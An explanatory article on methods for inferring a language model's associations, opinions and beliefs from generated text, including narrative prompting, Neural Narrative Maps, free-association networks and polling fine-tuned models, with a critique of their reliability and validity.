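# Inferring a language model's opinions and beliefs from the stories and other text it generates

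## What it means to read an opinion out of generated text

Researchers use several methods to read opinions out of text generated by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They prompt a model for stories, lists or word associations, sort the responses into categories, and use the counts to draw a conclusion, or *reading*, about the model's associations, opinions or beliefs. These methods are related to the older methods of opinion polling and newspaper content analysis, and some copy the projective tests in which a psychologist shows a person an ambiguous picture and asks for a story about it.

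In an early use of these methods, *Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI*, Feldman, Dant and Rosenbluth (2022) built diagrams from the output of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They offered these "Neural Narrative Maps" as "insight into the organization of information, opinion, and belief in the model". That is a large claim to base on generated text, and judging it requires some idea of where the text comes from.

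### How a model produces a story

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's toy example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words, with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats, with new probabilities computed for the longer text each time, until the program draws a token that marks the end.

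Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. The program divides each score u by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words in the example are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program in effect always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives exactly the same text every time.

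At ordinary settings, one prompt yields a distribution of texts, and any single story is one draw from it. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with an invented bird, the "floober". They gave GPT-3 an opening sentence about it, and the model continued with a fluent paragraph on mating displays and small wings. By running the same prompt repeatedly, the researchers could chart the range of birds the model might describe.

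The draws within one text also depend on each other, because the model conditions on what it has already produced. A story that opens with a starving wolf at the edge of a village is likely to portray later wolves as threatening too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured a similar effect in two models. They sampled five passages of reasoning about the same question, then collected several probability estimates after each one. The choice of passage accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. A hundred separately generated stories therefore give more evidence about how a model tends to portray wolves than one long story with a hundred wolves in it.

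The probabilities depend on training, which has two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Along with grammar and facts, it learns patterns in how people write. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that has repeatedly seen "The professor said that he" comes to associate professors with male pronouns. The second phase, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic manner and stated views. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and now also on reasoning problems with checkable answers.

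*Narrative prompting* means asking a model for a story or other continuous text instead of a direct answer, and analysing what it contains. The hope is that stories will show patterns that direct questions would miss, because post-training heavily shapes direct answers. But post-training also shapes stories, so a story doesn't show what the model was like before post-training.

### Associations, opinions and beliefs

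Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times for a short story about a wolf, and the wolf is dangerous in 80 of the stories.

An *association* is a tendency of two concepts to appear together in a model's output more often than a stated baseline predicts. The strength of the association depends on the baseline. If the researcher also asks for stories about foxes and 20 in 100 of those have a dangerous fox, danger is four times as common with wolves. If the researcher instead compares wolves with bears, and 78 in 100 bear stories have a dangerous bear, danger is hardly more common with wolves. The model may produce stories in which large predators in general are a threat.

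An *opinion* is a position on a question that the facts alone do not settle, such as whether farmers should be free to shoot wolves. It is possible that none of the hundred stories contains one, since a story in which the wolf eats the sheep is compatible with either position.

Belief is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as, roughly, the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. Representationalists hold that a believer must have an internal representation that has the right content and plays the right role in its thinking. Interpretationists look to behaviour instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system believes something if attributing the belief to it, along with suitable desires, captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see.

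Researchers who study language models mostly use a *functional* sense of belief, close to Dennett's, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as believing that thing helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, adopt this definition and add that it leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for the same purpose. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and argues that someone eventually has to determine whether a model has real beliefs and desires. That is a fair philosophical point, but the functional sense is useful for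 interpreting stories because researchers can test whether a model has beliefs in that sense.

Smolin and Wilder carried out such a test. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different prompts to a model, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision, for instance whether to accept a bet on it. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about the case, and required the chance of each yes-or-no decision to rise steadily with it:

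logit Pr(decision j = yes | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β describe how readily and how sharply a given prompt turns belief into a yes. If it makes sense to speak of belief, the z inferred from some of the answers should predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. They were much worse for weaker models.

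This is the best evidence so far that "belief" in the functional sense can be more than a figure of speech, but it also raises a problem for narrative prompting. None of the 16 prompts asked for a story, and for the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other responses together. A method that uses stories therefore has to show that it finds something a direct question does not.

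In the wolf example, a functional belief that wolves are dangerous would have to show up outside fiction, such as in the model's advice to a family planning to camp in wolf country or its estimate of how many people wolves attack in a year. A model could fill its fiction with savage wolves and still give the family accurate, reassuring figures. In that case, "writes traditional wolf stories" would predict its behaviour much better than "believes that wolves are dangerous".

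### From prompt to conclusion

However different they look, the methods share one chain of steps: a prompt, the generated text, coding, aggregation and a conclusion.

A model responds to more than the sentence the researcher types. Many systems add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's words without showing it to the user, and the model's output depends on that too. The request for a story also affects the output. Stories usually need trouble of some kind, so if the prompt "Write a story about a wolf" produces a dangerous wolf, part of the danger may come from the word "story".

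*Coding* turns free text into categories or scores. The coder, whether a person or a second language model, needs a rule, and narrative theory helps show what that rule must settle. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) separates the events of a story from the way the text presents them and from the act of narrating, with its narrator and implied listener. If terrified villagers hunt a wolf that turns out to have harmed nobody, a coder who goes by the events will call the wolf harmless, but one who counts menacing descriptions will call it dangerous. The choice between these rules could by itself change a count of dangerous wolves from eighty to sixty.

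Coders also make plain mistakes, whose effect on the total is easy to calculate once the error rates have been measured. If a coder catches 90 per cent of the dangerous wolves but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones, a count of 80 out of 100 corresponds to about 86 dangerous wolves, because 0.9 × 86 + 0.2 × 14 is roughly 80. Measuring the error rates requires careful people to code a sample of the same stories. Such thorough checking is not yet the norm. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a study of papers in eight leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments, found that a single aspect of validity dominates current practice.

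Aggregation reduces the coded stories to a number, here 80 per cent, and the conclusion is a claim about what that number measures. Two ideas from measurement theory, reliability and validity, apply to every step in this chain. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. *Validity* is how far it captures what it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. The share of stories with dangerous wolves might come out at 80 per cent every week for a year and still measure the model's grasp of fairy tales rather than its opinion of wolves. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) describes the usual remedy in the social sciences, checking that a measure correlates with measures of related concepts and stays distinct from nuisance factors. In the wolf example, one nuisance factor is that any story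 needs a threat.

### What eighty dangerous wolves could show

The most modest conclusion is that, given this prompt at this temperature, this model makes the wolf dangerous in about four stories out of five. To support it, the researcher needs enough stories, coding that has been checked, and a record of the model version and settings. If 80 of 100 stories have a dangerous wolf, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. The conclusion includes the temperature because, at a temperature near zero, all 100 stories would be the same and the count would be either 0 or 100. This conclusion describes the texts and implies nothing about the model's beliefs, but a publisher who plans to sell generated bedtime stories would still want this figure.

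Saying that the model *tends* to connect wolves with danger is a bigger claim, and it requires sampling more prompts. Another thousand stories from the same prompt would narrow the interval for that prompt but wouldn't show whether the association holds for others. The researcher has to vary the wording and the genre, perhaps also the language and the persona (the character or author whose voice the text takes on), and run each variant with a comparison animal. Twenty prompts with fifty stories each are much better evidence of a tendency than one prompt with a thousand. If wolves are still dangerous in a ranger's field notes and a child's letter to a zoo, the association is broad. If they are dangerous only in folk tales, the finding is limited to that genre. Calling the tendency a belief, even in the functional sense, also requires the evidence from advice and estimates described above.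 *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested for this kind of coherence by checking whether models' answers stayed consistent under paraphrase and whether changing one belief also changed the beliefs it entails.

Some researchers are more interested in the people whose writing the model learned from than in the model itself, and would take the eighty wolves as a sign that those people fear wolves. Supporting that claim requires evidence from outside the model, either a survey of those people or at least the training text. The model's stories alone are weak evidence, since people retell "Little Red Riding Hood" without being afraid of wolves. Jurafsky and Martin also note that authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training data. Developers then filter that data before use.

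Post-training adds another distortion. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on every scale except "enticing", where it fell just below. The post-trained model scored significantly lower than the base model on "good", "safe" and "alive", and below the human range on all three. Someone using the post-trained model's answers to infer the views of the people who wrote the training data would therefore think them gloomier than the base model's answers suggest. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models and uses a questionnaire rather than stories.

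The most ambitious conclusion is that "wolf" and "danger" are linked somewhere in the model's numerical activity, and that this link produces the stories. Text alone cannot establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same text. One model might have a general connection between wolves and danger that affects everything it generates about wolves, while another might have learned only that a story with a predator needs a victim. Both could return 80 out of 100. To tell them apart, researchers need to examine the *internal representations*, the patterns of activity that carry information about a concept. Preferably, they would also intervene by altering such a pattern and checking whether the stories change as predicted.

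Even if researchers found the relevant information stored inside a model, representationalists would still have to ask whether it was a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's internal states can store information without being beliefs, and that even minds with beliefs have many representations that are not beliefs. Smolin and Wilder do not try to resolve whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Feldman and colleagues said in 2022 that their maps give insight into how belief is organised in the model, which is a conclusion about the inside of GPT-3, although they drew the maps from its output.

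## Mapping concepts by asking a model for related ones

Feldman and colleagues mapped concepts by asking GPT-3 which concepts are close to a given one, then asking the same question about each concept it listed. The resulting *concept map* is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations that a model produced when prompted. Other researchers build such networks with the free-association test, a much older tool in which a person reads a word and replies with the first words that come to mind. Whether either kind of network represents a mind, as it appears to, depends on how its links were produced.

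### Building a Neural Narrative Map

The procedure needs a starting concept, or seed, and a prompt template, which is a sentence with a gap in it. For countries, the template was 'A short list of countries that are nearest to "{}", separated by commas:'. A program keeps a queue of concepts to ask about, which at first holds only the seed, and works through it as follows:

1. Take the concept at the front of the queue, put it in the gap and send the prompt to GPT-3.
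2. Parse the reply, which here means splitting it at the commas into separate names.
3. Look up each name in Wikipedia and discard it if it has no entry.
4. If the name is already on the map, link it to the concept in the prompt.
5. If the name is new, create a node for it, link it in the same way and add it to the back of the queue.
6. Repeat until the program has sent a set number of prompts.

The paper's printed version of this loop mistakenly never updates the variable that holds the current concept, so every link would connect to the original seed and the map would be star-shaped. The accompanying text makes clear that each link should start from the concept in the latest prompt.

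Suppose the seed is "wolf", the template asks for the animals most like a given animal, and the program stops after three prompts. With invented replies, a run might go like this:

| Concept in the prompt | Reply | New links | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | dog, coyote, fox | wolf–dog, wolf–coyote, wolf–fox | dog, coyote, fox |
| dog | wolf, fox, snarlhound | dog–fox | coyote, fox |
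| coyote | wolf, dog, jackal | coyote–dog, coyote–jackal | fox, jackal |

Wikipedia has no entry for the snarlhound, so the program drops it. The finished map has five animals and six links. The jackal is linked only to the coyote. Its missing link to the fox means very little, because the program stopped before asking about either animal. On any such map, concepts near the seed tend to have more links partly because the program reaches them first. The program also asks about each concept only once, so each list is just one of many that GPT-3 might have produced. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replies vary, but they found them consistent enough to make maps.

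The network so far is only a list of nodes and links. To draw it, the researchers used ForceAtlas, a *force-directed layout* in the network-drawing program Gephi. This type of layout treats links as springs and makes all the nodes repel one another. It moves the nodes a little at a time until the forces balance, which tends to leave densely connected nodes close together.

A simple version shows what the distances mean. Let the spring between two linked nodes at distance d pull with force d, and let any two nodes push each other apart with force k/d, where k is a constant that the user sets. If the map has only two nodes, with a link between them, they come to rest where d = k/d, so d = √k. Now add a third node with a link to the second. The three nodes settle in a line, and the third pushes on the first from a distance of 2d. The new balance is

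d = k/d + k/(2d), which gives d = √(1.5k) ≈ 1.22√k

The original two concepts are now 22 per cent further apart, although the model has produced nothing new about them. Distance on the map therefore depends on the other concepts shown and how the drawing program works, as well as on the model's replies.

### Countries and philosophies

Geography is a sensible test of the method because anyone can check the result against an atlas. When the researchers asked for countries that border Italy, GPT-3 listed France, Switzerland, Austria, Slovenia, San Marino and Vatican City, which is exactly right. They then ran the loop on Central America and judged that the resulting diagram compared well with a real map, though they reported no score.

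The Central America map is good evidence that GPT-3 could list neighbouring countries, but weaker evidence that it had anything like an internal map. Central America is a narrow strip in which most countries border only two or three others, so correct lists of neighbours almost determine the order of the countries, and the layout program then spreads them out.

Feldman and colleagues started the philosophy map with utilitarianism and hedonism as seeds. The prompt stated that a given philosophy was closely related to several others and asked for a short list of similar ones. The finished map linked cynicism to atheism, Pyrrhonism, stoicism and skepticism. Feldman and colleagues attributed this cluster to a shared commitment to reason and skeptical inquiry. They reported finding no explicit links between the Wikipedia pages on these philosophies, which suggests that the map was not just a copy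 of Wikipedia's links.

The researchers checked only that each name in the two maps has a Wikipedia entry, so Wikipedia did not confirm the links, although they describe both maps as validated against it. If GPT-3 had listed Portugal as a neighbour of Guatemala, Portugal would have passed. The check can catch invented countries and philosophies, but the interesting claims are all in the links. The prompt also makes false links more likely, because it states that every philosophy has close relatives, which encourages GPT-3 to list some even for a doctrine that has none.

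Later researchers dealt with the problem for factual topics by labelling each link with a relation, such as "educated at". *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) starts from a seed such as Alan Turing, asks a version of GPT-3 which relations apply to him, and then asks for the answers. The prompts let the model reply "Don't know". Because the links are labelled, people can check whether each one is true. Across 140 seeds, about 82 to 92 per cent of the extracted facts were correct.

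*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) runs a similar loop on a much larger scale. Its queue at first drifted into translations and facts about words, a problem called "topical runaway", so later attempts followed up only named entities, such as people and places. The prompts in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) restrict the model further, to a single topic such as the ancient city of Babylon, by telling it to return an empty list for anything else. An unrestricted Neural Narrative Map could also drift, and after enough prompts its outer regions might have little to do with the seed.

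### Letting a person group the replies

For subjects like ethics, where the links between ideas can't be checked against an encyclopedia, Feldman and colleagues built an interactive tool in which a person parses and checks the model's replies. The user sends a prompt, selects a useful part of the reply and files it under a topic heading. The tool draws a line from the source of the prompt to that heading and uses a force-directed layout to arrange the headings as they accumulate. A text-matching model can suggest which existing topics are most similar to a new piece of text.

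The researchers used the tool to map military rules of engagement, the rules on when soldiers may use force. One prompt asked for rules like "It is better to overreact than underreact". One reply was "If in doubt, empty your magazine", which the user filed under "kill the enemy". Another was that it is better to have fired all your ammunition than to have none left when you need it. This makes no sense, but the researchers thought it would probably get past an automatic filter, so human judgement improves the map in this respect. As the map grew, headings such as "careful", "hold fire" and "duty" clustered on one side and "masculine", "fire back" and "kill the enemy" on the other. The researchers interpreted this as a gradient from lawful to lawless.

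To test the map, they wrote a script of eight statements in which a commander orders a base not to engage the enemy during a cease-fire and a subordinate gradually disobeys. The text-matching model places each statement at the heading that contains the most similar text. Both of the commander's statements land on "careful". The subordinate's six orders, with their distance from the commander on the map and the similarity of the two men's words, came out as follows:

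| Part of the subordinate's order | Heading | Map distance | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold your fire" | duty | 88.6 | 0.59 |
| "Verify targets" | careful | 0.0 | 0.72 |
| "take them out" | kill the enemy | 134.1 | 0.74 |
| "Weapons free" | self-protect | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| "take these guys down" | the enemy | 142.3 | 0.42 |
| "Don't let survivors get away" | kill the enemy | 134.1 | 0.60 |

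Feldman and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support using maps to judge whether someone is following a commander's intent. Their best evidence is the third row, where the wording of "take them out" and the sentences around it is closer to the commander's than that of any other order in the script, yet the map puts the order far from him. Text similarity also ends almost where it began, so it shows no steady movement from obedience to war crime.

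But the map also makes a clear mistake by putting "Weapons free" closer to the commander than "Hold your fire", even though "Hold your fire" repeats what he wants and "Weapons free" abandons it. Distance on this map therefore does not measure loyalty to the commander's intent. The mistake may have happened because "Hold your fire" landed on "duty" by matching a sentence about a soldier's responsibility to disobey illegal orders.

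The paper also reports a correlation of 33.2 per cent between map distance and text similarity, but does not say whether it is positive or negative. The figures in the table give about −0.30, as expected if orders further away on the map also have less similar wording. But with only six pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or reversed. Even a high correlation would not have shown that the map works, because the researchers argue that the map should catch what text similarity misses. A proper test would need people who had not built the map to rate how far each order departs from the commander's, preferably across many scripts by other writers.

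A deeper problem is that the map partly reflects the person who sorts GPT-3's replies. Feldman and colleagues report that it makes "masculinity biases" visible, because the "masculine" heading has strong ties to "kill the enemy". In their worked example, however, a person filed the prompt about overreacting under "masculine" before GPT-3 replied, then filed one of the four replies under "kill the enemy". None of the replies mentions men or masculinity. GPT-3 was asked for aggressive rules and gave one, but the person made the association with masculinity. Asking several people to sort the same replies without seeing each other's headings would give some idea of how much the map depends on who does the sorting.

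### Emotional associations with mathematics

Free-association networks avoid this problem by fixing the rule for links in advance. The researcher gives a cue word, asks for the first words that come to mind, and links the cue to each reply. Psychologists have used this test on people since Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, so there are large collections of human replies for comparison.

Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, used the test to study attitudes to mathematics. They gave each model ten cues, including "math", "physics", "school" and "art". For each cue, they asked the model to give three words that came to mind, rate each word from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and rate the cue itself. They collected at least 159 responses for each cue, to match an earlier study of 159 high-school students.

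The researchers then converted the ratings into emotional labels. A word counted as negative if the median of its ratings was significantly lower than that of all the ratings from the same model, and as positive if it was significantly higher. The rest were neutral. Around "math", the networks looked like this:

| | Different words linked to "math" | Rating of "math" | Negative words | Words with no emotion in a standard word list |
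|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 30 | 1.8 | 61% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 134 | 2.0 | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 149 | 3.3 | 10% | 74% |
| Students | 48 | 1.8 | 46% | 84% |

GPT-3 linked mathematics with "boring", "tedious" and "frustrating", and ChatGPT linked it with "stressful" and "dreadful". GPT-4's associations were much more positive, although they still included words such as "intimidating" and "struggle". The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that such results can change within months and that findings from GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not hold for language models as a whole.

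Some features of the design make the comparison less clear than it appears in the table. The prompt asked for words and emotional ratings together, which may have steered the models towards emotional words. GPT-3's high share of emotional words is consistent with this. The labels are also relative, so if a model rates nearly everything highly, a word with a fairly high score could still be labelled negative. The rating of "math" itself, which is the most opinion-like result in the table, comes from a direct question and doesn't require a network.

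The researchers were cautious about treating the models like participants in a psychology experiment. Many experiments connect people's free associations to theories of memory, but the researchers wrote that this connection is mostly absent for language models, and that a model trained on many authors may not resemble any individual. They therefore put more weight on differences between the models than on the comparison with students.

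More recent work supports that caution. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025) compared networks with scores on mathematics anxiety questionnaires, in two groups of undergraduates and in students simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Real students with more anxiety had networks in which "anxiety" was more prominent and "math" had a more negative tone. The simulated students did not show this relationship. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026) collected networks from almost a thousand people and matched them with GPT-based "digital twins". In the human networks, science had positive associations, while mathematics and statistics had more anxious ones, especially among people with high mathematics anxiety. The twins were poor at reproducing the parts of that anxiety that depend on context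 and experience.

A negative word that a student associates with "math" is informative about her because it correlates with other things, such as how anxious she reports being. The models these researchers tested produced negative words without those correlations.

### The "LLM World of Words"

Ten cues cover only a small part of a vocabulary. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) used more than 12,000 cues from the "Small World of Words", a collection of replies from people. They gave each cue 100 times to each of three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, and asked for three words each time, which produced about three million replies per model.

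Each link in the resulting networks is weighted by the number of times the reply occurred. If "cat" comes up 20 times in response to "dog", the link from "dog" to "cat" has a weight of 20. The researchers then simplified the networks by ignoring the direction of links and keeping the larger weight when two words each produced the other. They also removed links that occurred only once and words missing from WordNet, a large database of English words. Some cleaning was necessary because Mistral sometimes replied to unrelated cues with words from the instructions, such as "input" and "output".

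The models' networks differed a good deal from the human one. Even among words that a model's network shared with the human one, 69 per cent of the human links were missing from Mistral's network, 70 per cent from Llama's and 84 per cent from Haiku's.

To validate the networks, the researchers used semantic priming, an effect in which people recognise "nurse" as a real word faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "doctrine". A simulation called spreading activation imitates this in a network. Suppose "doctor" starts with 100 units of activation, keeps half and passes on the rest in proportion to the weights of its links. If it links only to "nurse", with a weight of 30, and "hospital", with a weight of 20, then "nurse" receives 30 units and "hospital" 20. Each word then passes on half of what it has, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If the network reflects how words are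 related, "nurse" should end up with more activation when the simulation starts from "doctor" than from "doctrine".

The researchers tried this with 50 target words, each paired with one related and one unrelated starting word. All four networks gave the expected result, with effect sizes between 0.86 and 0.87. People also tended to react faster to words that received more activation, with correlations between activation and reaction time of −0.61 to −0.66.

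Every network's effect size was close to the maximum, which by the usual formula is about 0.87 for 50 pairs. But the test was easy: one item, for example, was whether "coral" is closer to "reef" or to "snob". A good thesaurus would probably be enough to pass it. The networks all did about equally well, even though the others share less than a quarter of their links with the human one, so the results don't show which of them better represents how people, or models, associate words. They do show that the links contain information about which words are related, but the test did not measure attitudes.

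The researchers nevertheless used the same simulation to measure gender stereotypes. They started activation from pairs such as "woman" and "man" and compared how much of it reached 25 stereotypically female adjectives and 25 stereotypically male ones. Of the four networks, Llama had the weakest stereotyping for the female adjectives (an effect size of 0.15, against 0.69 for people) but the strongest for the male adjectives (0.72, against 0.70 for people). Llama can therefore count as more or less stereotyped than people, depending on the list of adjectives.

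In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) extended the method to religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party. They argue that careful prompting can create "proxies" for a model's internal representations, much as psychologists infer people's implicit attitudes from behaviour. The method is practical because it works on models whose internals are not public and applies the same measure to models and people. But the evidence that free associations reflect stable implicit attitudes comes from people, so researchers need separate evidence that the method is valid for models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares association data directly with models' internal activity.

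### How closely models' associations match people's

Some of the difference between human and model networks comes from the model's settings, such as temperature. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) repeated the procedure with 490 cues and three models at four temperatures, using only the first word of each reply. A hundred people gave an average of 38.4 different first words per cue. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 14.5, Llama 6.8, and Qwen, the largest model, 1.4.

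For the cue "beach", 47 per cent of people replied "sand". Mistral gave that answer in 49 per cent of its replies, Llama in 31 per cent and Qwen in all of them. A network built from any of these sets of replies would link "beach" to "sand", but the link's weight would be more than three times as large for Qwen as for Llama. The human figure comes from 100 different people, and one person who always thinks of sand first would also give that answer 100 times out of 100. Qwen's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it associates beaches with sand more strongly than any person does. Rodriguez and colleagues accordingly describe Qwen as behaving like a single typical person rather than a varied population.

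Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced Mistral's average from 14.5 different words to 2.9, and raising it to 2 increased the average to 33.8. The higher temperature brought the model closer to human variety, but the extra words were less typical of people. Qwen's average hardly changed, reaching only 2.6.

The "LLM World of Words" does not report the temperature used. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for it without success, and their preliminary experiments suggested that it was probably not the default of 1. In the simplified networks, words had about 8 links on average for Haiku and 26 for people. Without the temperature, it is hard to know how much of that difference comes from the model rather than the temperature setting.

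People do not give more varied responses than models in every study. In the 2023 study of mathematics, ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced almost three times as many different words for "math" as the students did. The studies used different models, prompts and settings, any of which could explain the reversal.

*The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared Slovenian speakers with three models on 40 strongly emotional words. The average overlap with human replies was 23 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 14 per cent for GaMS, a model specialised in Slovenian. The overlap between two groups of people typically stays below 40 per cent, so these results are better than they sound.

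All three models replied to negative words more negatively than people did. On a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive), human replies to words such as "death" and "defeat" averaged 0.37, while the models averaged between 0.25 and 0.29. People often reply with opposites, such as "victory" for "defeat", which pulls their average towards the middle, and the models almost never did. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this explains the gap, so it may not show that the models have a gloomier attitude. The researchers also warn that 40 cues are too few for general conclusions.

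In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) asked 30 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for chains of 20 associated words instead of single replies, and measured how far apart in meaning the words were. The best models matched ordinary American adults but fell short of professional actors. The models' scores also correlated at 0.74 with their creative writing rankings on a popular leaderboard. This suggests that association data can predict something outside the test, although here it was creativity and not opinion.

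There is little evidence on current models. The newest model Vintar and Javoršek tested dates from early 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues, publishing in 2026, used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 differed a lot from ChatGPT on mathematics, so the specific associations in these studies may not hold for today's models.

### What a link means

On the automatic Neural Narrative Maps, a link between stoicism and cynicism means GPT-3 listed one as a philosophy similar to the other at least once. In the interactive version, a link means someone decided a reply belonged under a certain heading. In a free-association network, a link means one word came up among the first replies to another, and the link's weight shows how often.

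None of these is an association yet, because none includes a baseline. "People" and "time" may come up in response to thousands of cues because they are common words. Abramski and colleagues partly correct for this in the "LLM World of Words" by adjusting the activation levels of words that are central to the whole network. The Neural Narrative Maps do not correct for it.

Even a strong association between concepts doesn't make a claim that could be true or false, as a belief does. The sample data from the "LLM World of Words" include "anxiety" as a reply to "mathematics". A model could give that reply because it treats mathematics as frightening, because it has learned that many students find it frightening, or because "mathematics anxiety" is a common phrase in writing about education. A psychologist who loves mathematics and studies the anxiety it causes might well give the same reply.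 A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism could both list hedonism as a closely related philosophy, and the resulting maps would look the same.

Asking a model for named relations comes closer to revealing its beliefs, because an answer like "Turing was educated at Cambridge" is at least a claim. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* treats any such statement by a model as a belief, and as knowledge if it is true. Belief in the functional sense requires much more than this.

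Researchers have also studied networks that connect whole attitudes. Ma (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes on a wide range of subjects, including pairs with little obvious similarity. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) also examines how well models capture the way beliefs go together. A link in such a network means that people who hold one view tend to hold another. This is more relevant to opinion than a link between "beach" and "sand", but it describes other people's opinions. A model can know which views go together without sharing any of them, just as a political pollster can.

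As with the dangerous wolves, researchers can test whether a link reflects a model's own belief by checking whether it helps predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. They could ask models with positive and negative networks around "math" to advise a hesitant student on whether to take an optional mathematics course. If the models with negative networks discouraged the student more often, even when the student had good grades, the networks would have helped predict how the models treat mathematics. Abramski and colleagues (2023) raised the concern that such negative associations could worsen students' anxiety, but they measured only the word lists and ratings and left the effect on users to future research.

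## Polling a model trained on one community's writing

A model trained on text from millions of authors gives little idea of what any one group of them thinks. Some researchers have therefore trained a model further on the writing of a single group, such as Republicans on Twitter, and then questioned it as a pollster would question a sample of people. This further training on a smaller set of texts is called *fine-tuning*, and the method built on it has four steps:

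1. Collect a group's texts and fine-tune a model on them.
2. Give the model the start of a sentence and let it continue, often 1,000 times.
3. Code each continuation, for example as positive or negative.
4. Treat the shares of the codes as the distribution of opinion in the group.

The conclusion is about the group rather than the model, so it holds only if the model's output matches the group's texts and those texts match what the group thinks.

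### Tweets about COVID-19

In *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models*, Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned three copies of a small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They trained one copy on about 7 million tweets that used the word "covid", another on 25,768 that used "sars-cov-2", and the third on 14,950 that used "chinavirus". They expected these words to select tweets from the general public, people interested in the science, and people who used an arguably racist name for the virus, respectively.

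Each model continued each prompt 1,000 times. A program extracted the first noun or adjective after the prompt, and a sentiment classifier labelled the whole continuation positive or negative. For "Dr. Fauci is a", about the scientist Anthony Fauci, 13 per cent of the chinavirus model's continuations were positive, against 33 per cent for the covid model and 54 per cent for the sars-cov-2 model. For "Donald Trump is a", the chinavirus model had the highest share of positive continuations, at 44 per cent, against 28 and 27 per cent for the other two.

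Removing "a" from the end of the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a" changes the results. The full prompt produced "hero in the war against COVID", "medical genius" and "liar", while "Dr. Fauci is" produced continuations such as "at it again", "100% correct" and "out of the spotlight". The article has to be followed by a noun phrase, and a noun phrase describing a public figure often expresses an opinion of him. If the coder records only the first noun, the shorter prompt yields "spotlight" and the full prompt yields "hero" and "liar". This rule also reduces "dangerous man" to "man", which loses the opinion.

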